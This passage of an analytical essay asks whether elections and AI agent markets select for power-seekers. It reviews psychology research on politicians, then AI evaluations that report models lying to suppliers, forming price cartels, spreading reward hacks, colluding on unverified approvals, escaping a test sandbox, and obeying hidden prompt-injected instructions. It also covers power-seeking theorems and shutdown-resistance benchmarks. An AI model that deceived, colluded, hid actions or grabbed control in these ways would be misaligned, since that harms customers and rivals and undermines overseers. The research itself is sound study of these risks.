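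The widest study of this kind is *Too honest and humble to run for office?* (van de Wardt, Bundi and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 11,610 people in Canada, Denmark, Israel, the Netherlands and Switzerland. It measured honesty-humility with four statements that respondents rated from 1 to 7, and asked about four steps toward becoming a candidate. People with lower scores were more likely to have taken each step, after adjustment for gender, age, income, education, political interest and other traits.

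| Step | Chance at the lowest honesty-humility | Chance at the highest | Change as the score rises from 4.5 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has thought about running | 38% | 13% | −6 points |
| Feels at least somewhat qualified | 65% | 29% | −9 points |
| Has received a request to run | 14% | 6% | −2 points |
| Has run | 21% | 2% | −3 points |

Few people score near either end, so the last column, which covers the middle half of the population, gives a better idea of ordinary differences. A drop of three points is still substantial for an activity that fewer than one in ten respondents had ever tried.

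The third row suggests that parties do not correct the skew among those who want to run. It can't show that recruiters prefer less honest people, because such people may put themselves forward more or accept invitations more readily. Van de Wardt and colleagues could not separate these explanations. All four answers are also self-reported, and an immodest person may exaggerate how qualified she is or how often others have urged her to run.

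The pattern agrees with one part of Bernheim and Kartik's model, in which dishonest people have the most to gain from office. The model also predicts that the most selfish and the most public-spirited people will both be keen to run. Van de Wardt and colleagues looked for a similar U-shape in honesty-humility and found none. The chance of having run fell as scores rose, most steeply among people with very low scores. But honesty-humility is not the same as public spirit, so this is only a loose test of the model.

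However, Schumacher and Zettler (2019) found that candidates for the Danish parliament reported more honesty-humility than the general population. Van de Wardt and colleagues suggest that politicians may flatter themselves in surveys more than anonymous members of the public do. They also suggest that less honest people may be common in local politics, where most of the candidates in the five-country survey probably stood, but drop out on the way to parliament. If so, contests would undo some of the skew created by who chooses to run. Voters do say that they prefer politicians with more honesty-humility than they have themselves. The five-country survey can't settle the matter because it didn't collect data on who won.

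In the United States, *Do we only have narcissists to choose from?* (2023) found more narcissism among people who had run for office. Earlier work had covered only people who said they would like to run. The study measured narcissism by asking respondents a single question, whether they were narcissists, which misses anyone who doesn't know it or won't admit it. Other American research links running for office to empathy, and in the five-country survey agreeable people were somewhat more likely to run. So the people who run are not simply the worst-natured part of the population.

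### Who gets chosen to lead?

Psychologists distinguish leadership emergence, or whether others see someone as a leader, from leadership effectiveness, or how well that person leads. Emergence is a form of contest selection, and the most detailed evidence on it concerns narcissism. *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) combined 18 samples totaling 3,131 people and found a correlation of 0.16 between narcissism and emergence, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with effectiveness, as judged by supervisors, colleagues, subordinates or results, was 0.03, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

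First impressions explain part of the gap. The correlation between narcissism and emergence as a leader was 0.18 when the people judging had known the candidate for less than a week and 0.09 when they had known the candidate longer, although the samples were too small to be sure the difference was real. In an earlier experiment by Paulhus, groups met for discussions over several weeks. After the first meeting, members described the narcissists as confident and entertaining. By the end, they described the same people as hostile, arrogant and cold.

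Grijalva and colleagues attribute the rest to extraversion. Narcissism has a correlation of 0.55 with extraversion, which in turn has a correlation of 0.33 with emergence. If groups choose extraverts and pay no attention to narcissism itself, narcissism should still have a correlation of 0.55 × 0.33 = 0.18 with emergence, and the observed figure is no higher than that. Holding extraversion constant, the standard formula for the remaining effect of narcissism gives

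(0.16 − 0.55 × 0.33) / (1 − 0.55²) = −0.03,

or practically nothing. In the terms philosophers of biology use, groups select for extraversion, and there is selection of narcissism because the two are correlated traits.

That doesn't rule out a role for love of power, however, because psychologists count assertiveness as part of extraversion, so adjusting for extraversion may remove some of the behaviour at issue. *Predicting Leader Emergence with Bright and Dark Traits* measured dominance separately. Leaders in that study were less Machiavellian and more agreeable than other people, which contradicts the idea that the ruthless rise to the top. They were also more dominant. Dominance, extraversion and openness still predicted leadership after the analysis allowed for the overlap between traits, but Machiavellianism and agreeableness did not.

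The results for psychopathy are weaker still. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019) combined 92 samples and found a weak positive correlation between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader. Iowa State University (2018) quotes Credé as saying there is "nothing to suggest every executive suite is staffed by psychopaths". The paper also found a weak negative correlation with leading effectively. People with psychopathic tendencies did clearly worse at "transformational" leadership, which means inspiring followers and helping them develop.

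The averages hide a difference between men and women, though. Landay and colleagues found that men with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more successful at becoming leaders, but that these tendencies made almost no difference among women. Others also rated men with these tendencies as slightly more effective, and women with them as less effective. Writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms conclude that organisations fail to screen out men with such tendencies when choosing leaders. The weak positive correlation among men fits that conclusion, since effective screening would have made it negative.

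Ratings of effectiveness may also miss harm. *Narcissism and Destructive Leadership* (2025) combined 24 samples and found a correlation of 0.44 between a leader's narcissism and destructive leadership, meaning conduct that harms subordinates or the organisation. This is far stronger than any link between narcissism and becoming a leader. Even a slight tendency for narcissists to gain power could therefore matter a good deal to the people under them.

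### Able politicians and honest officials

Some of the best evidence on who enters public life is more encouraging. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) uses Swedish records on all municipal politicians and members of parliament. For men, the records include the army's conscription results for intelligence and a psychologist's assessment of their capacity to lead. Male politicians scored higher on both than the people they represented. They also scored higher than others from the same families, so a privileged upbringing does not explain the difference. Politicians came from all social classes in roughly the same proportions as the population.

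These results count against the fear that able people leave politics to those with no better options, at least in Sweden. They also avoid the problem of self-report, because the politicians took the tests as young men, long before most of them entered politics. But the results concern ability, not motive, so politicians who are clever and good leaders may also be fond of power.

Research on honesty comes closer to measuring motive, and its results vary by country. For *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017), Hanna and Wang asked Indian students to roll a die 42 times in private and paid them more for reporting higher totals. An honest student can expect a total of about 147, since the average roll is 3.5. If a group's totals are too high, some of its members must have lied, though the totals can't prove which ones. Students who reported higher totals were more likely to want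 government jobs. Among government nurses who played the game, those who reported higher totals were more likely to be fraudulently absent from work.

Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019) found the opposite in Denmark. In *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, they gave students a dice game that likewise rewarded undetectable lies, and the more honest students preferred public service. The dishonest students cared more about money and preferred better-paid private jobs. Barfort and colleagues calculate that higher public salaries would draw more dishonest people into Danish government.

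The most likely reason for the difference is what each job offers. In a country with widespread corruption, a government job can bring bribes and the chance to skip work without punishment, which are worth more to a dishonest person than to an honest one. In Denmark, one of the least corrupt countries, a dishonest person who takes a government job gives up a higher private salary and gets little in return. The entry models would predict this pattern. Two countries are too few to prove the explanation, since India and Denmark differ in many other ways, and both studies recorded which jobs students wanted, not which they later took. Still, the contrast makes it unlikely that public office attracts dishonest people everywhere.

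### How large is the skew?

How much a correlation as small as 0.16 matters depends on how selective the contest is. Suppose that narcissism and leadership ratings both follow a bell curve, and that the people with the highest ratings become leaders. The table shows what share of leaders would then come from the most narcissistic tenth of the population. It uses both the overall correlation that Grijalva and colleagues found and the lower one for people whose judges had known them for at least a week.

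| Share of people who become leaders | Correlation of 0.16 | Correlation of 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 12% | 11% |
| 1 in 10 | 16% | 13% |
| 1 in 100 | 19% | 15% |

Without any skew, every figure would be 10%. A contest for a rare position could nearly double the share of highly narcissistic people among leaders, but four out of five leaders would still not be highly narcissistic. If narcissists were also more likely to enter the contest, their share would be higher.

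These numbers hold only if a correlation found in small groups also applies to powerful positions, which is doubtful. Two thirds of the samples on emergence consisted of undergraduates, and most of the studies used exercises such as leaderless group discussions. The correlation was 0.17 for undergraduates and 0.12 for working adults. Real promotions usually follow months or years of acquaintance, which should weaken the advantage of a good first impression. In real elections, though, voters often judge people they have never met.

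Self-report can distort results much more. Grijalva and colleagues found that the correlation between narcissism and leadership effectiveness rose from 0.03 to 0.29 when leaders rated their own effectiveness. Researchers who relied on these self-ratings would have concluded that narcissists lead well. Questions about honesty have a similar weakness, because the people with the most to hide have the most reason to lie.

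Tests with real money avoid much of this, but researchers have not yet given the ones that measure love of power to the people who matter most. Gomez-Martinez and Herz recruited their participants from an online panel, and neither the surveys of candidates nor the studies of leaders included a test like theirs. Narcissism, dishonesty and dominance may each accompany a taste for power, but a modest and honest person can have it too.

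## What plays the part of candidate, voter and office among AI agents?

A deployer deciding whether to list an agent on a market faces much the same choice as a citizen deciding whether to run for office. Listing the agent costs something, and the deployer earns nothing if a rival wins the job. When five agents bid to handle a small firm's purchasing for a month, the agents are the candidates, the firm is the voter, and the contract, with its authority to spend, is the office. The economic models of candidacy partly apply to this market.

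| In an election | On a market for agents | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | An agent that a deployer enters | The agent doesn't choose to enter, and one deployer can enter thousands |
| Voter | A customer, a platform or another agent | One customer can decide alone, and a platform can remove a candidate |
| Office | A contract, permission, budget or position that others depend on | Copies of one agent can hold many offices at once |
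| Cost of running | Computing and setup | The deployer pays, and the agent gives up no career |
| Rewards from office | Fees, data and further access | Most of them go to the deployer |
| Fixed preferences | The model's training, the instructions and the memory | People can change all three |

A permission can be a more powerful office than a well-paid contract. If only one agent can approve a firm's payments, everyone in the firm who needs to buy something depends on that agent, even if its fee is tiny.

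Some models cost much more to run than others. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), by the AI agent testing company Andon Labs, describes a test in which a model starts a simulated vending machine business with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. Running OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol for the simulated year costs $104 in fees, while running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra costs $810. Astra made slightly more money, averaging $15,515 to Sol's $14,428.

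If those sales were real, a deployer would keep $14,705 after fees with Astra and $14,324 with Sol, so it would enter Astra. In a business with a tenth of the sales and the same computing needs, it would keep about $740 with Astra and $1,340 with Sol, so it would enter Sol. This resembles Dal Bó and Finan's case in which better candidates have higher costs, so only a valuable office attracts them. Andon Labs found that Sol lied to suppliers and Astra never lied, so deployers who cared only about fees would fill the market for small jobs with the model that lies.

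### Deployers do the entering

People can run for office because they want power, but wanting power does not get an agent listed, so selection at entry acts mainly on deployers and the instructions they write.

Suppose that listing a purchasing agent costs $100, that each agent has a one in five chance of winning the job, and that the job pays $400. An ordinary deployer can expect to earn $80, which is less than the listing fee, so it stays out. Another deployer also owns a supply business and could use control of the client's accounts to steer an extra $200 of profit to itself. It can expect a fifth of $600, or $120, so it enters and instructs its agent to ask for that control. The agent that reaches the market therefore seeks power, even if the model it runs on has no tendency to seek it. The deployer's position is like that of the bribe-taking politicians in Caselli and Morelli.

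In Caselli and Morelli's model, able citizens stay out of politics because of what they can earn privately. But an AI agent that is excellent at writing software can do that job and bid for purchasing contracts at the same time, as long as somebody pays for the computing. So one of the main reasons for a shortage of good human candidates largely disappears for agents, and only the difference in fees between the two kinds of work remains.

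Deployers can also enter the same agent many times, whereas a citizen can stand only once in an election. If a customer picks at random among twenty agents that look equally good, a deployer with ten copies among them wins half the time.

### Traits that change after entry

A deployer can copy a successful agent exactly and put the copies to work the same day, whereas a party that likes a successful politician has to look for someone similar. Inheritance among agents is therefore more faithful than in biology, but only until somebody changes the model, the instructions or the memory.

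Hammond and colleagues describe selection on AI agents both in training and after release. In training, developers use gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to improve its score and so reinforces whatever behaviour scores well. Hammond and colleagues compare this to the development of a single organism, and they compare people's choices among released models to the forces that decide which organisms survive and reproduce. They consider gradient descent the most important selection pressure on today's most powerful systems, but think that replacing agents based on their performance after release could become more important later. They add that people can rewrite and recombine an agent's software almost at will, so its behaviour can change much faster than a biological trait.

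When a developer releases a new version of a model, every agent that switches to it may gain or lose a trait at once, whether or not the trait was winning contracts. In Andon Labs' July 2026 tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games against other models. In the September tests, its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, by contrast, was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. Such changes between versions belong to the transmission term in Price's equation, and they could easily be larger than the effect of competition.

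Memory can change an agent as well. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, had pairs of agents check each other's work under a rule they could not satisfy, with a reward that favoured approval. The pairs learned to approve work without verifying it, and kept doing so after Cahyono told them the reward had stopped. When a newcomer replaced one partner, the other still approved unverified work, and if the reward was still offered, the two began colluding again. Wiping the agents' memory ended the collusion in every case, a remedy that isn't available for politicians who pick up bad habits in office.

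Agents can also pick up misconduct from one another without anyone copying winners. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automatic check. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as having failed. The effect carried over to a new problem, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among agents that had seen an empty record.

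In a market where agents can read each other's work, cheating could therefore increase through imitation alone. Vaid did not test whether power-seeking spreads the same way. If it does, testing an agent before it enters the market will predict its later conduct less well than a personality test predicts a politician's.

### Do leading models differ enough?

Contest selection needs variation among agents, and there may be little of it. Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models. However, the widest recent comparison of misconduct suggests that models still differ greatly. It is part of the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, and it tests how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and scores each by the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.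 Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them.

The scenarios take place in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect.

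| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The four models with downloadable weights scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small gaps in the table may be due to chance, but the gap between the highest and lowest scores is far too large for that. Models from the same developer can also differ greatly, as Google's do. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but Faisal says it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

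But cheating is not the same as seeking power. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. This harmed the other team but gave the agent no control over it. An agent can also seek power without cheating. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating if it falls outside the task's scope or if the rules explicitly prohibit it. A bidder that openly asks for sole control of a firm's supplier accounts, and gets the firm's consent, may meet neither condition.

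The two traits could still be correlated. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that such a model may behave worse when the stakes are higher. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment. But a low score on one kind of misconduct doesn't guarantee a low score on another. Opus 5.5 cheated in only 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, yet in Andon Labs' test it told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about a fifth less than the prices the model had really paid.

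### Tests of power-seeking itself

*SysAdmin* (Azarm and Wei, 2026) provides the most direct measure of power-seeking, which it defines as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task requires. This is close to the definition used here. The test puts a model in charge of a simulated Linux system and checks for five kinds of behaviour: self-preservation, increasing its own autonomy, acquiring resources, modifying its environment and concealing what it does. An AI judge assesses the model's conduct, and Azarm and Wei correct the judge's errors using a sample labelled by people.

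After this correction, they estimated rates between 0 and about 5%, depending on the model. They found that models more often followed a task's literal wording but missed its purpose, or resisted changes to their goals. When they explicitly told models to seek power, the test detected power-seeking every time, so the low rates don't seem to come from an insensitive test.

Selection can act on even a 5% rate of power-seeking. Suppose one model seeks power on 5% of its jobs, another never does, and seeking power on a job doubles the number of copies an agent leaves afterwards. The first model then leaves 5% more copies on average than the second, an advantage that could turn a small minority into a majority if it lasted. If seeking power usually loses an agent the job, the first model instead leaves slightly fewer copies than the second.

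Instructions probably cause more variation than differences between models do. Azarm and Wei's check suggests that a deployer who wants a power-seeking agent can often get one by asking, even from a model that almost never seeks power unprompted. The skew in which deployers enter agents could therefore matter more than which models they use.

Circumstances also matter, and *Instrumental Choices* (2026) was designed to separate their effects. It uses 168 samples per model to test whether agents resist shutdown or acquire resources while working with files and tools on a computer. The tasks vary eight conditions, including whether anyone is monitoring the agent, how clear its instructions are, and whether the honest way to finish the task is blocked. Varying the last condition helps distinguish agents that take extra access because they are stuck from those that take it even when they aren't.

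*PropensityBench* (2025) instead uses power as a temptation. It puts agents under rising pressure, including by offering them more formal authority, from less than 5% of an organisation at the lowest level to 99.9% at the highest. This is closer to the laboratory games in which people pay for power, because it tests what an agent will do to get power.

It can be hard to decide what counts as power-seeking in a competitive setting. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of simulated communities of agents, counts an attack on another agent as power-seeking if the attacker already has enough to survive, and as self-preservation if it needs the resources to stay alive. Without that distinction, a harsh market would appear to be full of power-seekers just because many of its agents were close to ruin. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) found that businesses run by agents often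 went bankrupt in its simulation, and that pressure to recover losses changed which tools the agents chose, sometimes leading them to choose illegal ones.

### What buyers reward

Whether any of these traits spreads depends on the customers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which agents act for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks their agents questions, receives proposals and pays for one. Each customer wants one to three items, such as dishes from a Mexican restaurant, and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating. The larger market had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

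A purchase counts as a success only if it includes everything the customer wanted. The customer's gain is then

U = V × F − P,

where V is the value of having the need met, F is 1 if the purchase meets it and 0 if it doesn't, and P is the price. Bansal and colleagues set V at twice the average price of the items. A customer whose items cost $20 on average therefore gains $22 from a suitable meal at $18 and loses $18 on an unsuitable one at the same price.

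Open entry gives buyers more candidates, but the customers' agents made poorer choices when they had more businesses to choose from. When they received the three most suitable businesses, the best models came close to the highest possible total gain. They did much worse when they had to search for themselves. Increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred reduced customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see.

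Speed mattered more than anything else Bansal and colleagues measured. Customers' agents accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Even the AI model that compared offers most chose the first 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. In the models of candidacy, voters choose badly because they can't see what candidates are like, whereas these agents could have compared three offers but mostly didn't wait for them.

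A preference for speed could favour power-seeking indirectly. An agent that must ask its deployer before committing to a price will answer later than one with standing authority to commit, so deployers would have a reason to grant more authority in advance. Bansal and colleagues did not test this.

The experiments did test whether businesses could win by manipulation. Some business descriptions contained fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or hidden instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable, and hidden instructions often diverted all their payments to the manipulative business. How much a seller gains from dishonesty would therefore depend on which model the customer's agent uses.

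These results come from models more than a year old, and newer ones may be more patient. Buyers and sellers also did not learn from earlier rounds. A customer that could learn might start waiting for the second offer after paying for several bad meals.

### Businesses that agents run against each other

Andon Labs' Vending-Bench Arena comes closer to a contest for power, because several models run vending machines at the same location and can affect each other's sales. The July 2026 games included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The aim was to make more money than the other models, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026). The agents could email one another under pseudonyms and write to a "management" address, which acknowledged every complaint but never intervened.

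Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost each agent $1.50. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the new price, Sol asked management to penalise or disqualify it. Across all the runs, however, Opus broke 11 truces, Sol two and Kimi one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus also paid customers a total of only $8.54 in refunds across six games.

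Breaking a truce is dishonest, but it gives an agent little power over anyone. Opus 5 went further by setting up a wholesale business unprompted. TechFeed reports that it offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, had made a similar plan. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes its reasoning about a competitor: "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". These are the clearest cases of power-seeking in the Arena, because a rival that depends on an agent for its stock can no longer set its own prices freely. The power-seeking looks instrumental, since both models were trying to make money.

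The scoring may encourage such plans. Hammond and colleagues expect competition to produce aggressive or deceptive dispositions especially when selection depends on performance relative to others. Suppose an agent can earn $100 without affecting its rival, or earn $80 in a way that costs the rival $50. The first choice makes more money, but if the two agents were level before, it puts the agent $100 ahead, while the second puts it $130 ahead. An agent paid by customers for finished jobs therefore does better with the first choice, while an agent ranked against its rival in a league table does better with the second.

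Even so, the worst-behaved models did not consistently make the most money. GPT-6 Astra never lied and has the highest average balance in the single-player test. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won their April matchup with clean tactics, while Opus lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Fable 5 formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations, yet Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs* says the model underperformed on Vending-Bench.

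Some results suggest instead that misconduct helps agents make money. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had dropped the deception and power-seeking of earlier versions and also made less money. In September, GPT-6 Sol won three of four Arena games while lying to suppliers and keeping goods it had not paid for. Opus 5.5, which refused to collude, finished with $8,094 to Sol's $10,530. But Opus 5.5 also lied to suppliers, and Grok 4.7, which misbehaved in more ways than either, came last with $7,930. These comparisons are all between models that also differ in ability, so they can't isolate the effect of misconduct.

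## When does seeking control help an agent win?

Whether markets select for power-seeking AI agents depends on whether trying to gain power helps them win, after accounting for the downsides of trying. An agent that runs a vending machine and tries to make a rival depend on it for stock presumably expects to earn more that way. Many writers on AI risk argue more generally that capable agents will tend to seek power whatever their task, because power helps with nearly every goal. If they are right, control should also help agents win contracts, and markets should select for agents that seek it. But most of this argument concerns how useful power is to an agent that already has it, rather than the net benefit of trying to get it.

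### Power as a means to almost anything

Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the argument its modern form. Some intermediate goals improve an agent's chances of achieving many different final goals, so agents with very different final goals may pursue the same intermediate ones. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. The usual example is staying switched on, since an agent that is switched off can't pursue any goal. Other examples are acquiring money and computing power.

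Sole control of a firm's supplier accounts would help an agent that buys the firm's supplies, whether the firm wanted low prices or fast delivery. The agent would have a reason to seek that control even without the intrinsic preference for power that some people have. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left an isolated test environment and entered the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face to pursue their assigned objective, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *OpenAI autonomous AI agent escaped security test and hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

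### More goals favour the branch with more options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) stated the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They considered an agent that moves between a fixed set of states, each with some reward. The list of rewards, called a reward function, represents the agent's goal. They asked how many reward functions make each move the best one, so that they didn't have to guess the goal.

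In the video game Pac-Man, ghosts chase the player through a maze. Suppose an agent playing the game will die if it goes left, but if it goes right, it will reach a fork where it can take either a cherry or an apple. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) considers agents that value these three endings at 10, 5 and 0, in every possible order.

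| Value of death | Value of cherry | Value of apple | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

An agent can rank the three endings in six ways. Two of the endings are on the right, so its favourite is there in four of the six rankings, and in those cases going right is best. This is true even if the agent has no survival instinct.

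Turner and colleagues proved a general version. Suppose the options on the right include a copy of those on the left, so that swapping the labels of some states would turn the left-hand options into part of the right-hand ones. Suppose also that the agent can't reach either group by another route. If we then reassign any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting reward functions favour going right as going left.

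They define the power an agent has in a state s as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)].

V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from state s onwards. Each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can't change. E is an average over possible reward functions, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. An agent in a high-power state could do well at many different goals.

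If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, permanent shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state from which the agent can choose which of two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. With n states to choose from, power is n/(n + 1), so ten options give 0.91 and a hundred give 0.99. Each extra option adds less than the last, so even a small penalty for acquiring each one would eventually outweigh the benefit.

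Turner and colleagues also showed that agents which maximise their average reward over the long run usually do best by avoiding shutdown, because they cannot leave that state once they enter it. They conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others. They acknowledge that researchers do not yet formally understand when seeking power takes power away from other agents. They also give an example of an environment where seeking power is not the most direct way to achieve most goals.

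Their theorems cover only agents that always make the best possible move. Turner and Tadepalli showed that a weaker condition, retargetability, is enough. An agent's decision-making is retargetable if changing some setting, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one group of outcomes to another. If every setting that leads to the smaller group has n variants of its own that lead to the larger group, then at least n times as many settings lead to the larger group. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2. An agent that goes left whatever its settings is not retargetable, so the result does not apply to it.

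Ability also matters. In Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game, a player who leaves the first room can reach far more final screens, so most reward functions give a capable learner a reason to leave. DQN, an older learning method, explores too poorly to get out of the room under any of the reward functions Turner and Tadepalli considered. They speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable. If so, the general-purpose models on an agent market should be highly retargetable, because deployers value their ability to switch between jobs.

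### From counting goals to predicting agents

Thorstad argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue power just because power would be useful to it. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Likewise, an agent with several goals may turn down power that would serve one of them but conflict with another.

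He also objects to the counting. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would create many more reshuffled versions of him that prefer crime, without making him any more likely to commit one. Training likewise makes some goals far more probable than others. An earlier version of the argument, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), adds that the theorems leave out designers' choices, so they establish at most that designers need to use some judgement.

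Thorstad's "Dreamland" example raises a further problem. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Perhaps agents would enter, which would give designers an easy way to make them harmless. But if agents would see that counting sheep is much like being shut down, the number of states on a branch is a poor predictor of what they will do. This objection is hard to answer because the modeller decides how finely to divide the world into states.

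Thorstad is less convincing on how far moral understanding protects against misconduct. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for the right reasons. But an agent can give good moral answers and still behave badly when money is at stake, as several models did when they lied to suppliers in Andon Labs' vending tests.

He mainly argues against the claim that agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Market selection can act on much weaker power-seeking, because even a slight advantage in copying can make a trait common over many rounds. It also doesn't require designers to choose goals at random. Deployers adjust their agents to make money, so the question is whether control helps agents do that in particular.

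### Some kinds of power cannot be ranked

Tarsney finds some truth in instrumental convergence but doubts that it predicts much. He defines power as the range of probabilities that an agent can give to different outcomes. If one option lets an agent do everything another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to take it than the other. If the first option widens the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to take it, and would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it. Real options rarely meet these conditions, because most close off some possibilities while opening others.

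Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. Tarsney compares an easy-to-please agent, which values nine of the outcomes at 1 and the other at 0, with a hard-to-please agent, which values only one outcome at 1.

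| Agent | Expected value of ruling out one outcome | Expected value of boosting one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The agents choose differently, so any measure that ranks one of these options as more powerful will be wrong about one of the agents. Tarsney proved that every complete ranking of options by power has this problem when nothing is known about an agent's goals.

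In a market, the rule for copying agents could have a similar effect. If deployers drop only agents that go bankrupt, an agent mainly needs to avoid bankruptcy, and a guaranteed contract may be the most useful form of control. If they copy only the top earner, a good chance of a very large gain matters more, and an agent might do better to gamble on dominating the market. An agent may get no advantage from gaining the wrong kind of power for its market.

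Tarsney thinks predictions based on instrumental convergence are more reliable for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. Such predictions may be of little use when many agents compete and seeking power is risky and means giving up other things. An open market with hundreds of agents looks more like this competitive case, at least until one agent becomes dominant.

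### When one agent's power costs another

One agent's power, in Tarsney's sense, doesn't have to reduce another's. He imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they suggested. Each therefore has complete power over the order. Conflict becomes more likely when agents want different things and won't give way.

Edouard Harris applied Turner and colleagues' definition of power to agents on grids in a series of experiments that includes *Misalignment-by-default in multi-agent systems* (2022). On a three-by-three grid, an agent in the centre has more power than one in a corner because it can reach any square in two moves, while the agent in the corner may need four. In a maze, an agent that cares only about the next few steps has about the same power at every junction, but for an agent that plans far ahead, power is concentrated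 in a few central squares. Two far-sighted agents could therefore want the same squares even if their final goals were unrelated.

Harris tested this with one agent that represented a person and another that represented a dominant AI system. Their final goals were independent, but positions that were useful to one were often bad for the other. In a later experiment on a larger grid, this conflict grew stronger when the two agents could not occupy the same square.

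These results show how agents whose goals don't conflict can still come into conflict over the means of achieving them, but not how common this is. The agents followed optimal strategies for randomly drawn goals, so Thorstad's objection to counting goals applies here too. Harris considers the set-up a useful model of a world where AI is already dominant, but not of the transition to such a world. The grids also leave out customers, who could respond to a grab for control by going elsewhere.

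### How large an agent must be for control to pay

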